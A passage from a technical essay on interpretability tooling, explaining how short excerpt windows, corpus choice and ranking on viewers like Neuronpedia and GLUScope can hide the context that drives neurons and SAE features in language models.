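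However, −0.98 is only the best score among the rules that the language model wrote. A better score is possible for a rule about the current token, because a rule that was true only for some irrelevant token would score about zero. If the weight's effects on different tokens add up, the −0.98 rule picked out tokens on which the weight does harm, and using the weight only there would be about twice as bad as removing it. It is fairer to compare 0.83 with zero, and that gap still separates a good description from a useless one.

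Both tests used the same weight and the same model input, and differed only in how much text a rule could use. Based only on the test that allowed less text, the weight would have been classified as uninterpretable. A reader who sees only a few words around the peak token can make the same mistake about a neuron.

### What one weight can't settle

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim use this example to justify the eight-token window in the rest of their study. It shows that eight tokens are better than none, but not that eight are enough. Python strings often run to more than eight tokens, which can leave the opening quotation mark outside the window a rule uses. That may explain some of the gap between 0.83 and a perfect score. Repeating the test with 16, 32 and 128 tokens, on a few hundred weights, would give much better evidence of how long an excerpt should be.

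The window also limits the study's broader findings. Most of the rules concern a single token, and the longer ones rarely involve more than two or three neighbouring tokens. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim consider this consistent with weights that act locally. But a language model that sees only 17 tokens can hardly propose a rule about something 50 tokens back, so the rules would look local even if many weights did not act locally.

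About 15% of the nonzero weights in the code model had a rule that reliably worked on new text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call their figures a lower bound, partly because their rules can't easily track something across a whole prompt, such as whether a string is still open. It is unknown how many of the other 85% failed for that reason. Even among the weights that feed the circuit's two quotation-mark neurons, the scores range from 0 to 1.

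Some rules in the study also use the token after the current one, for example to check whether it is a word ending. The loss measures how well the model predicts that token, so a rule that uses it has information the model didn't have and can pick out the places where the weight happened to help. This probably inflates some scores, but it doesn't affect the argument for looking at earlier text in the string example.

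Code also suits this method unusually well. A quotation mark either opens a string or closes it, and a few lines of Python are often enough to determine which. A rule about tokens that identifies an interview is much harder to write. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested two ordinary models, in which most weights aren't zero, and found reliable rules for only 1.5% and 0.4% of the weights. The method therefore can't yet measure how much context matters in the kind of model that most viewers cover.

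A weight's place in the "string-closing circuit" is also only weak evidence of what it does in the full model. Gao and colleagues find circuits by deleting parts of a model until only those needed for a task remain. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, used a similar method on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The method found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 parts. In other circuits, some parts responded to different things once the rest of the model was removed. The scores of −0.98 and 0.83 don't depend on the circuit, because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim changed a single weight and left everything else in place.

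## Neurons that respond to the whole passage

The tests in the previous section shorten or edit a text to find which earlier words a neuron's activation depends on. For some neurons, no single word makes much difference. A context neuron responds to a property of the whole surrounding text, such as its language or subject, and dozens of words may each add a little to its activation. These neurons are the hardest to understand from an excerpt, because readers look for the cause in one place when it is spread across the passage.

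### From Base64 to French and German

"Softmax Linear Units" (SoLU), a 2022 Anthropic paper, describes an early example, a neuron in a one-layer model that appeared to fire on Base64, a way of writing binary data as a long run of letters and digits. The researchers could check this from the model's weights, because a neuron in a one-layer model affects only the prediction of the next token. This neuron makes random mixed-case strings more likely and common English words less likely.

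In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) systematically searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that respond to a whole passage. They used sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from the activations of only a few neurons. Training a probe limited to one neuron amounts to finding the neuron that best predicts the property. For languages, they averaged each neuron's activations over each passage from the European Parliament's proceedings and trained the probe to identify the language. They did the same for the programming language of files on GitHub and the source of documents in the Pile. They found neurons for French, US patents and the programming language Go, among others.

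A high average activation on French text can mislead, since a neuron that fires only on French nouns would also have one. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also recorded the activation on every token. In the billion-parameter model, one neuron fires on the keyword "return" only when the code is in Go, though many programming languages use it.

The researchers then ablated the neurons by fixing a neuron's activation at zero on every token, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In the smallest model, ablating one neuron raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average, and ablating context neurons barely changed the loss on other kinds of text. In the largest model, the loss on French rose by only 0.2%. The smallest model has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000, so the larger model probably has other neurons that perform much of the same function.

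In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at a German neuron in the smallest model, neuron 669 in layer 3. They collected 10,000 of its activations on German text and 10,000 on English text, fitted a threshold to 16,000 of them, and tested it on the other 4,000. The threshold separated the languages with an F1 of 0.97. When they fixed the neuron at its average value on English text, the model's loss on German rose by more than 10%.

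Part of that damage is direct, because the neuron makes common German tokens more likely. The rest comes through later neurons that respond to particular three-token German sequences, but only if the German neuron is active. Ablating the German neuron more than doubled the loss on sequences that Quirke and colleagues chose because they depend on it. A reader who labels one of these later neurons with its German sequence leaves out its dependence on the German neuron, but will rarely go wrong, since the sequence hardly ever occurs outside German text.

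A high probe score doesn't establish what a neuron does. At some point in training, 229 neurons in the small model distinguished German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85, but most soon stopped doing so, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were on section headings.

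### How six attention heads summarize the text

Gibson worked out how one model could compute such properties. The attention block in GPT-2 Small's first layer has twelve heads, which gather information from earlier tokens separately. Each head gives every token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Gibson splits the weight on the token *x*ᵢ at position *i* into two factors:

*w*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ · *c*(*x*ᵢ) / *D*, where *D* = Σ *p*ⱼ · *c*(*x*ⱼ)

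Here *p* depends only on the position and *c* only on which token is there. The values of *p* also add up to 1, and they are the weights the head would use if every token were the same. Both factors also depend somewhat on the current token, so Gibson keeps it fixed as " the". The split is an approximation because GPT-2 mixes position and content when it rescales its internal values. This approximation typically moves about 5% of a head's total weight to the wrong positions.

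In six of the heads, *p* falls slowly with distance. An earlier post by Gibson, *contextual attention heads in the first layer of gpt 2*, describes the fall as an exponential decay over about 50 tokens. Three other heads put most of their weight on the last five tokens, which suits them to recognising words and short phrases.

The softmax denominator *D* makes attention hard to analyse because it depends on all the tokens at once. In the six broad heads, though, it hardly varies within one kind of text, because *D* is a weighted average of *c* over the earlier tokens, and averaging over more tokens reduces the variation. If the tokens were independent draws from a fixed distribution, the variance of *D* would be the variance of *c* times the sum of the squared values of *p*. For a head that spreads its weight evenly over *m* tokens, that sum is 1/*m*, which is 0.2 for five tokens and 0.02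 for fifty. The standard deviation of *D* would therefore be about a third as large with fifty tokens as with five.

Words in real text are not independent, so Gibson also measured the denominators on 1,000 web texts. They clustered around a common value, more tightly in some heads than in others. They varied most in three heads, where they depend on how many stop words, such as "the" and "of", the text contains. Program code, which has an unusual share of stop words, gave outlying values in two of the heads.

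If *D* is treated as a constant, the effect of one earlier token no longer depends on the others. The combined contribution of the six heads to a neuron's input is then approximately a linear summary of the text:

context input ≈ Σ *p*ᵢ · *v*(*x*ᵢ)

For each neuron, *v* assigns a fixed number to every token in the vocabulary. Word order matters only through distance, so the model's input is in effect a bag of recent words.

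Suppose the last 50 tokens each have a weight of 0.02, ten of them are British spellings or place names with *v* = 6, and the rest have *v* = 0. The context input is then 10 × 0.02 × 6 = 1.2. Deleting any one of the ten lowers it to 1.08, and changing "colour" to "color", which has *v* = −6, lowers it to 0.96.

### Finding context neurons from the weights

Everything in *v* comes from the model's weights except the six denominators, which Gibson gets by running the model once on a calibration text with an average share of stop words. For each of the 3,072 neurons in the first layer, a program computes *v* for the whole vocabulary and keeps the neuron if the twentieth-largest absolute value exceeds 5. Using the twentieth value presumably screens out neurons that have large values for only a few tokens.

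Gibson mentions hundreds of context-sensitive neurons in the abstract, but chose the paper's threshold to keep at least 100. According to another post, *positional kernels of attention heads*, a threshold of 5 leaves about 100 neurons, or 3% of the layer. A lower threshold would keep more neurons, including ones that depend less on context.

For neuron 704, which distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, tokens such as " London", " favour" and " whilst" have the highest values of *v*, and " color", " gotten" and " Texas" have the lowest. The neuron adds up the evidence from each word, much as naive Bayes, the method behind early spam filters, does. The calibration text didn't activate neuron 704, so Gibson's method found it without any examples of it firing. A top list needs such examples, and it can't show the American words that count against the neuron.

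Other neurons in the list seem to be about astronomy, strength training, role-playing games and legal language. The list probably looks tidier than the full set, because the language model that wrote the labels, DeepSeek-R1, had instructions to leave out neurons that were dominated by odd fragments or seemed offensive. It based each label on the neuron's 50 highest tokens.

To check the predictions, Gibson put " the" at each position of a text in turn, ran the model and measured what the six heads contributed to the neuron. On 1,000 random web texts, the median correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.9485, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 14%. With that correlation, the unexplained share would be about 10% if the predictions were also right in scale and level. Some of the difference probably comes from a small systematic bias that Gibson noticed in some neurons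 but couldn't explain. On the Bible, which has an unusual share of stop words, the method consistently underestimated the context input of a neuron that responds to religious text.

This is strong evidence about the six heads, but a viewer displays the whole activation, which also depends on the current token and its near neighbours. Gibson tried to predict whole activations in an earlier post. The predictions were off by about 0.5 in either direction at individual tokens, though they were mostly right about when a neuron fires.

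The result also may not apply to other models. Gibson studied only GPT-2 Small thoroughly, and the rotary position encoding in Pythia and many newer models makes position and content much harder to separate. Gurnee and colleagues' context neurons can't be in Pythia's first layer, because the MLP block there receives only the current token. They found most of these neurons in middle layers, where a neuron can use summaries made by earlier layers.

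### An ordinary word at the peak

The broad heads average almost the same text at neighbouring tokens, so the context input changes slowly through a British article, while the current token's contribution can jump from one word to the next. The neuron's activation peaks wherever the current token and its neighbours happen to add most, which might be at " keen" in one passage, " the" in another and a comma in a third.

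A reader who compares the shaded words will see nothing in common and may call the neuron uninterpretable. If several peaks happen to fall on " the", the reader may instead conclude that the neuron detects definite articles. Both mistakes come from treating the word at the peak as what the neuron detects, when the response was already high across the passage and rose only slightly at that word.

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses independent component analysis (ICA), an older statistical method, to find directions in a model's internal state that have unusually extreme values on some tokens. One of these components in GPT-2 Small responds to gaming language. It scored 16.4 on the word "by" in "the healers get overwhelmed by the damage", and −0.3 on the same word in "the team gets overwhelmed by the workload". A reader who saw only "by" shaded might naturally guess that the component detects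 prepositions.

### Properties that every excerpt reveals

A short excerpt is still often enough if the reader looks at all of it, not just the shaded word. Any part of a French text is in French, so if a dozen excerpts are all in French and their peaks share nothing else, the neuron is clearly responding to French. The text after the peak is as useful as the text before it for recognizing this. Similarly, the last three or so tokens were enough, on average, to bring the gaming component back among the 15 strongest components.

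British English is less obvious, because most words are the same in British and American English. Suppose one token in 50 is distinctively British. A 37-token excerpt then has about a 53% chance of containing at least one such token, so roughly six of twelve excerpts would have a clue. A careful reader might notice, especially as the top passages probably have more clues than usual, but the excerpts would still omit many of the words that raised the activation. If the heads' weight falls by a factor of *e* every 50 tokens, the last 18 tokens account for only 30% of it and the last 128 for 92%, so even fairly short run windows preserve most of the activation of a neuron like 704.

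Readers can still disagree about how general the property is. On Neuronpedia, one SAE feature in Google's Gemma 2 27B has two automatic labels. One is "computational and technical terms", and the other describes chunks of Base64-style data.

Excerpts fail to show the property a unit responds to when the text states it once and the reader has to remember it. The minutes of a debate may name a speaker and then print 600 words of the speech. Excerpts for a unit that fires throughout that speech would show sentences about taxes or fisheries, without the speaker's name. The cue can also be a heading, as in the French interview, or a bracket that opened 40 lines earlier. A slightly longer excerpt won't help unless it reaches back to the cue.

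Another of Liu and Han's components responds when a text repeats the form of an earlier section header. It scored strongly on the "2" in a header that followed "Section 1". An excerpt that left out the first header would make the component look like a detector for headers in general.

### Smooth units and peaked units

Liu and Han also compared ICA components and SAE features in GPT-2 Small on a single sentence, in which a woman called Maya stops at a bank to deposit a check and withdraw cash. They picked the strongest component and the strongest feature at each token, then plotted all of them across the sentence. The SAE features mostly peaked on one token or a short span. Several ICA components varied more smoothly, including a financial one that stayed high around "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash".

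One sentence is weak evidence, although Liu and Han give similar plots for two other models. The comparison is also slightly biased against the SAE, whose features stay at exactly zero until the signal is strong enough. An ICA score has no cut-off, so the SAE's version would look more abrupt even if both methods had found the same direction.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, show that the signal continues after an SAE feature fires. They measured how far the model's internal state points in the feature's direction some tokens later. If this measure averages 2 over all text, is 10 when the feature fires and is 6 twenty tokens later, the state has kept (6 − 2)/(10 − 2), or half, of the increase. In two models, the increase faded more slowly in ordinary documents than in a control made of sentences from unrelated documents, so part of the persistence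 depends on the document's continuity. A viewer would shade the token where the feature fired and could leave the next twenty blank. Such persistence would also fit the observation in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* that conceptual features often fire at scattered positions.

Researchers can train SAEs to show more of this continuity. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains a chosen group of features to activate similarly on neighbouring tokens. Luo and colleagues instead let each feature carry over a learned fraction λ of its previous value. At λ = 0.99, half of a value is left after 69 tokens. In most features the value faded quickly, but in a few it faded slowly, and the slowest features predicted a text's subject nearly as well as features selected using subject labels. A peak-centred page would suit these slow features badly too, because their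 values build up over many tokens and tend to be highest late in a relevant stretch rather than at the most informative word.

A page centred on peaks therefore favours units that respond to one token or a short phrase. Across three models, Liu and Han found that components with more extreme peaks tended to need less earlier text, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. They note that components with a broader context are harder to explain from top examples. Their test stopped at 11 tokens, so it can't distinguish a component that needs 12 from one that needs 700.

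Max-pooling adds to the problem. Gurnee and colleagues mention that their French neuron also fires on French names in other languages. Suppose it averages 5 and peaks at 8 on a French text of 1,000 tokens. In an English article of the same length, it reaches 9 on one French name and stays at 0 elsewhere. Max-pooling ranks the English article first because its peak is higher. Ranking by the average would put the French text far ahead, 5 against 0.009, but would give low ranks to the best examples for a neuron that fires once per passage.

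The usual page probably works well enough for most units. When Liu and Han had annotators label 150 random components, 98 were mainly about a word, a short phrase or the form of a token. Only 25 fell into a mixed group that included global and long-range components. But a few units can matter a great deal, as the French and German neurons did in a model with 12,000 neurons.

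## Neuronpedia: dashboards built from 128-token texts

Neuronpedia, the largest public viewer, builds many of its pages by running a model on texts of 128 tokens. This is long enough to show that a unit responds to a word, a short phrase or the language of a text. But these pages can't show how a unit responds to text further back, such as a heading 600 tokens earlier.

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia, and one early experiment on the site collected explanations of neurons from the public. The site later added tens of millions of SAE features. On November 9, 2026, it returned to neurons on a much larger scale, announcing 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. Even if every explanation belonged to a different neuron, about 85% of the neurons would have none. Llama 3.3 70B is probably one of the nine models, since its menu on the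 site now includes "Neurons Layer 0". The same announcement introduced Liu and Han's ICA components to the site.

### What a dashboard contains

Neuronpedia calls a unit's page a dashboard and lists its main parts as top activations, top logits, activation density and live testing. The top activations are the coloured passages, and the density is the share of tokens on which the unit fires.

The top logits are the tokens that the unit makes most likely to come next, and a second list has those it makes least likely. For an SAE feature, the usual calculation needs only the model's weights:

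effect on token *v* = *d* · *u*ᵥ

Here *d* is the feature's direction, and *u*ᵥ is the list of numbers the model uses to score *v* in its final step. The calculation leaves out whatever later layers do with the feature, but it doesn't depend on any passage.

A reader can use these lists to correct a label without looking at any passages. Neuronpedia has a feature from layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B with the automatic label "references to groups or collections of entities". The tokens it promotes include "ings", "think", "ware", " hug" and "mates". With "group" in front, they become groupings, groupthink, groupware, group hug and groupmates. The feature probably fires on the word "group", and may not fire on mentions of a crowd or a committee.

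### How the software cuts excerpts

The dashboard software is based on sae_vis, a library that McDougall designed to replicate Anthropic's feature pages (*SAE Visualizer*, 2024). Decode Research adapted it to produce dashboards in large numbers and added a program that prepares data for Neuronpedia (*SAEDashboard*, 2024). The user chooses a model, an autoencoder, a corpus and the number of texts. The program runs the texts through the model and computes the activations for a batch of features at a time, 64 in Decode Research's example.

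To make an excerpt, sae_vis keeps a set number of tokens, called the buffer, on either side of the peak. A buffer of five, for example, gives an excerpt of 11 tokens. A peak at the third token of a text has only two tokens before it, so a tool with a fixed buffer must either shorten the excerpt or skip the peak. Since version 0.2.16, sae_vis has let users turn the buffer off.

The buffer affects only the display, so turning it off can't show text that the model never processed. The "Snippet" and "Full" buttons on a Neuronpedia page can't either, because they only change how much of each text is visible.

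A later version of sae_vis added a more useful feature for spotting missing context. Hovering over a token shows the number of the text and the token's position in it. If a unit doesn't depend on earlier text, its peaks should be spread fairly evenly over the 128 positions. If all twelve peaks on a page fall in the second half, which would happen by chance about once in 4,000 pages, the unit may need more earlier text than most tokens in these short texts have, so it is worth testing on longer ones.

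### One configuration panel, line by line

Each dashboard has a panel that lists the settings used to make it. The panel below is from Neuronpedia's page for feature 20156 in layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B-IT, a chat model from Google. The feature comes from one of the autoencoders in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for the Gemma 2 models.

| Line | Entry | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Source | layer_9, width_131k, average_l0_121 | An autoencoder with about 131,000 features, of which about 121 are active on an average token |
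| Prompts (Dashboard) | 24,576 prompts, 128 tokens each | The run windows, 3,145,728 tokens in all |
| Dataset (Dashboard) | monology/pile-uncopyrighted | The corpus for the dashboard, a version of the Pile |
| Features | 131,072 | The exact number of features |
| Data type | float32 | The computer stores each number in 32 bits |
| Hook name, hook layer | blocks.9.hook_resid_post, 9 | The autoencoder reads the model's internal state after layer 9, counting from zero |
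| Architecture | jumprelu | A feature stays at zero until its input passes a threshold |
| Context size | 1,024 | The length of the texts in the autoencoder's training |
| Dataset | monology/pile-uncopyrighted | The corpus for that training |
| Activation function | relu | The general family to which JumpReLU belongs |

"Context Size 1,024" describes the autoencoder's training. Readers can easily mistake it for the length of the passages, which is 128 tokens, and conclude that the model read eight times as much text as it did.

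The last token in a 128-token text has 127 tokens before it, and the average token has 63.5. Context more than 127 tokens back therefore can't affect the activations on the dashboard, even if the dashboard displays every token. The autoencoder was trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, where seven eighths of the tokens have at least 128 tokens before them, more than any token on the dashboard has. It could have learned a feature that depends on distant headings, and the dashboard could not show that dependence.

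Texts of 128 tokens can also cut off closer cues. Half the tokens have fewer than 64 before them, so a cue 64 tokens back falls outside the text half the time. The density shown for a feature that depends on such a cue will be too low. If a feature always needs a cue from several hundred tokens back, its density could be zero, and a reader may conclude that the feature is dead.

Feature 20156 has a density of 0.003%. If that figure comes from the dashboard's own texts, the feature fired on roughly 94 of the 3.1 million tokens. That is plenty if they all show the same word, but too few to show reliably how the feature behaves in different kinds of writing. Neuroscope's runs on the Pile covered 2 billion tokens, about 640 times as many. A pattern that occurs once in 10 million tokens would appear about 200 times in Neuroscope's corpus, but has a 73% chance of being absent from Neuronpedia's.

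When the number of tokens is limited, shorter texts let the dashboard sample more places in the corpus. The same 3.1 million tokens would make only 3,072 texts of 1,024 tokens, an eighth as many. For a feature that fires on a single word, the greater variety is more useful than the extra context. But the same text length has to be used for all 131,072 features, including any that need more context.

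### Other pages, other lengths

The settings differ between releases, and sometimes the gap between training and dashboard is much wider.

| Model | Texts on the dashboard | Total tokens | Training context | Dashboard corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 32,768 × 128 | 4.2 million | 128 | The Pile |
| GPT-2 Small (attention) | 36,864 × 128 | 4.7 million | 128 | OpenWebText |
| Gemma 2 9B-IT | 24,576 × 128 | 3.1 million | 1,024 | The Pile |
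| Llama 3.1 8B | 24,576 × 128 | 3.1 million | 1,024 | SlimPajama |
| Qwen3-4B | 16,384 × 128 | 2.1 million | 8,192 | The Pile |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10,000 × 128 | 1.3 million | not listed | Chat |
| Gemma 3 27B-IT | 238,145 × 512 | 122 million | not listed | Chat |

On Neuronpedia's page for Pythia-70M, the two lengths match, so the dashboard gives the model as much text as it had when the autoencoder was learning. The Qwen3-4B page has the widest gap. Neuronpedia lists a context size of 8,192 there, 64 times the length of the dashboard's texts. (The features on that page come from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input.)

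The newer Gemma 3 page is better because Neuronpedia used texts of 512 tokens for it, and almost 40 times as many tokens in total as for the Gemma 2 feature. A cue 100 tokens before a word falls in the same text as the word 80% of the time, compared with 22% for texts of 128 tokens. The French heading comes 688 tokens before *mais*, so the two would still never be in the same text.

Longer dashboards are useful only if the features still mean something on longer texts. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 autoencoders on the layers and sublayers of Llama-3.1-8B, and assessed how well autoencoders trained on the base model generalize to longer contexts. The autoencoders were trained on 1,024-token texts, but their dashboards use only 128 tokens, so the dashboards could be eight times longer without exceeding the training length. Beyond that length, good average results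 would support using the collection as a whole, but a few features could still behave differently without changing the average much. To check a particular feature, a researcher has to compare its activations on the same tokens with more and less text before them.

### Typing in a longer text

Readers can make that comparison for a single text in a dashboard's test field, if the field accepts enough tokens. *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research* calls typing in text "a weak form of red teaming", where red teaming means trying to break one's own explanation. This method is weak partly because people test only the texts they think of.

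Typing in new text works well when the reader has a specific doubt. Feature 20156 has two automatic labels, "dashboard" and "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code". Only the first covers car dashboards, so the reader can type "She left the map on the dashboard of her car" and see whether the feature fires. Similarly, trying *mais* in a novel and a tax form would reveal a unit that seems to be about interviews but fires on every *mais*.

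A reader can also use the field to restore context that the dashboard's texts cut off, for instance by pasting in the French interview from its heading down to *mais*. But a reader would try this only after suspecting that interviews matter, and 128-token texts give little reason to suspect it. The test also doesn't change the top list, so the next visitor will be just as likely to draw the wrong conclusion.

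A user can instead submit a text to Neuronpedia's search, which runs it through a model and returns the features that respond most strongly. Someone could submit the interview with and without its heading and look for features that respond strongly on *mais* only when the heading is included. This could find a feature whose dashboard looks weak or empty, because the search doesn't rely on the dashboard's texts.

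### Showing which earlier tokens mattered

Coloured passages show where a unit fires. For units that describe the output of an attention block, a page can also show which earlier tokens the activation came from. Attention builds its output at token *t* as a weighted sum over the tokens up to *t*, so the input to an SAE feature trained on that output splits into one contribution per token:

input at *t* = *b* + Σ *c*ⱼ, where *c*ⱼ = Σ *A*ₕ(*t*, *j*) · (*e*ₕ · *v*ₕ(*j*))

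The inner sum runs over the attention heads *h*. *A*ₕ(*t*, *j*) is the weight that head *h* gives to token *j*, *v*ₕ(*j*) is the information the head takes from that token, and *e*ₕ determines how the head's output affects the feature. The offset *b* is fixed. Researchers call *c*ⱼ the direct feature attribution, or DFA, of token *j*. McDougall added a display of the largest DFA to sae_vis in version 0.3.0.

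Suppose the French unit were a feature of this kind, with an activation of 9 on *mais*, 8 of which came from *entretien*. The display could then point to *entretien*, although the feature doesn't fire there and the ordinary colouring would leave it blank. This is the right fix when the model has read the context that drives the activation but the excerpt doesn't show it. It also helps when the cue is visible but the reader picks the wrong word, as with *non seulement* and *aussi*. It can't help with a 128-token text that doesn't contain the heading.

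If the heading were removed, the activation might not fall by exactly 8, because each head would redistribute its weight over the remaining tokens. The token with the largest contribution may also hold information that came from another token. By the middle layers, an earlier attention block could have moved information from the heading to a comma near *mais*, and the display would then show the contribution as coming from the comma. The formula also doesn't cover most of the units on Neuronpedia. A feature in the model's internal state after layer 9 depends on ten attention blocks and ten MLP blocks, and tracing it back to individual words takes much more work.

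One of Neuronpedia's attention features for GPT-2 Small shows why it is useful to see the earlier tokens. The feature promotes " apiece", " latter", " them", " respectively" and " trio", all words that refer back to people or things already mentioned. The page lists how much each of the layer's twelve heads contributes, with 0.32 for head 8, 0.14 for head 10 and at most 0.10 for any other. Readers can use these numbers to narrow down which heads bring in the information, but they need each token's contribution to find out which earlier nouns led the feature to promote " them".

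Newer dashboards make this easier. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) introduced pages for low-rank sparse attention (LORSA) in the model Qwen3-1.7B. LORSA, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, represents attention with many small units, only a few of which are active at once. When a reader hovers over a token in the top passages, the page shows the unit's attention pattern. In the site's circuit-tracing tool, another panel lists pairs of features, one at each position, that led the unit to attend from one position to the other. For the French example, the panel might show that the unit connects a word of contrast to a word for a type of document.

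Neuronpedia has a LORSA unit labeled "[from] => [from]", which apparently connects one "from" to another. With only the usual shading, the unit would probably look like a detector for the word "from". Hovering shows the connection, but only if both words are in the text that the model processed.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *HeadVis* that pages of activations have been essential for studying features and neurons, and they built a similar tool for whole attention heads. Anthropic's *headvis* code displays a head's top sequences and attention patterns, along with scores such as how much the head attends to the previous token. Lin and Chanin brought the tool to Neuronpedia in June 2026 for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, 2026).

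The most useful part of Neuronpedia's version for the question of context is a chart of the distances between each attending token and the token it attends to. If a head rarely attends more than ten tokens back, little is lost by showing it on short texts. Like the dashboards, the chart is limited by the length of its texts, so if many distances are close to that length, the texts are probably too short for the head.

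### The choice of corpus

Longer texts don't help if they come from the wrong corpus. Lin and colleagues had this problem in April 2026 with OpenAI's weight-sparse model, the small Python model whose individual weights Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied. Ordinary Python datasets contain comments, variable names and strings with words that weren't in this model's training data, and the resulting top passages were uninterpretable. The team removed or replaced strings with such words in an existing dataset and rebuilt the dashboards, with separate lists for positive and negative activations. The new passages were easier to interpret.

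Simplifying the corpus was sensible for a model meant to process simple Python, but passages that are easier to read don't necessarily give a more accurate picture of what a neuron detects. A neuron that fires mainly on unfamiliar strings would lose its best examples in the cleaned corpus and might seem to detect whatever activates it next most strongly. Keeping a small dashboard of ordinary code beside the simplified one would show how often this happens. Lin and colleagues advise caution because they had not fully validated the work.

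Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) described the best-known case of a corpus misleading researchers, the BERT neuron from Nanda's warning, which seemed to detect something different in each corpus. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) cite that work as one reason researchers turned away from neurons, and suggest looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards "John" both when the text is about who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, but its automatic label doesn't include the name. Neuronpedia's logit lists offer a similar check because they don't depend on the corpus, though they don't show which earlier text makes the unit fire.

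For chat models, both the corpus and the length of the texts limit what a dashboard can show. Gemma 2 9B-IT is a chat model, but the texts on its dashboard come from the Pile, which is mostly documents. A feature that responds to the start of a user's turn, or to a request the model should refuse, would have few good examples there. Neuronpedia solved that problem for Llama 3.3 70B by using real chatbot conversations, but cut them to 128 tokens. That is about a hundred words of English, enough for a question and the beginning of an answer. If a user mentions being a nurse in the first message and asks about a dose in the fifth, both messages will probably never appear in the same text, even for a feature that links them. The Gemma 3 page shows 512 tokens of conversation, so it is much more likely to include both.

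## GLUScope and the ranking of passages

Even with a suitable corpus and long enough texts, a passage may not appear on the page, because the tool ranks the passages and discards nearly all of them. GLUScope, published in February 2026, ranks them in an unusual way, and one of the neurons it displays shows how much an ordinary ranking can leave out.

Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers, on their 45,734 texts. They chose it because its training data are public. The texts average about 440 tokens, so the 1,024-token limit cuts off only some of them. The run took about five days on one graphics card and saved summary data for every neuron, so anyone can make a page for another neuron in about a minute.

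A list of 16 examples shows one peak for every 1.25 million tokens in the corpus. GLUScope would print 702 tokens of the French interview, from the beginning to two tokens after the peak, so the heading would be on the page but hard to spot. Gerstner and Schütze plan to shorten the texts further to help readers focus on what is relevant. If they cut from the beginning, the heading will be among the first text they remove.

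### What the two later tokens are for

The two tokens after the peak show what the model had to predict. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes six OLMo neurons from the last few layers, which are easiest to recognize by the words they promote. One promotes "well" and activates most strongly on the "Oh" in "Oh, well". Two later tokens are just enough to show the promoted word, since the first is the comma.

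Neuron 30.10972 (number 10,972 in layer 30, counting from zero) promotes "when". It responds strongly to "at" in the odd phrase "puts you on multiple webpages at as soon as". Gerstner and Schütze suspect that the original said "at once" and that a program replaced "once" with a synonym. They found what seems to be another version of the text online, which has "at when" instead. Many of the neuron's strongest responses are on "at" where "at once" would fit. GLUScope's cut would probably leave "at as soon", which is a poor clue, though better than "at" alone.

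The cut matters more for neurons in earlier layers. A neuron in the last layer affects only the prediction of the next token, but attention can carry an earlier neuron's output to much later tokens. A neuron that fires on an opening bracket may help the model close it 40 tokens later, long after the excerpt has ended.

Readers also can't see what the neuron does in the rest of the document. If the peak is at token 100 of 1,024, the page omits 922 tokens, and the neuron might fire on hundreds of them or on none.

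### Four combinations of signs

The toy neuron at the start used one set of weights. A gated neuron, the type in OLMo, Llama and many other newer models, has two. It uses them to compute two numbers from the same internal state, the gate value *g* and the in value *u*, and multiplies them after passing *g* through a function called Swish:

activation = Swish(*g*) · *u*, where Swish(*g*) = *g* / (1 + e^(−*g*))

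Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. In between, it dips slightly below zero. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives Swish's lowest value as about −0.28, at *g* = −1.28. The table shows the effect for each combination of signs.

| Gate value | In value | Swish of the gate | Activation |
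|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −1.28 | 2 | −0.28 | −0.56 |
| −1.28 | −2 | −0.28 | 0.56 |

A positive activation can therefore occur when the gate and in values are both positive or both negative. When the gate value is negative, the activation is never more than 0.28 times the size of the in value, but there is no such limit when the gate value is positive. So cases where both values are positive usually fill any list of the largest positive activations.

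GLUScope ranks texts separately for each of the four combinations and shows how often each combination occurs. It also ranks texts by the gate value, its Swish and the in value, so each neuron has 16 lists with up to 256 examples in total. The lists ranked by gate value can mislead readers, because the texts with the most negative gates may be ones on which the neuron has almost no output. For example, a gate value of −6 is far more extreme than −1.28, but its Swish is only −0.015.

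### The neuron that promotes "again"

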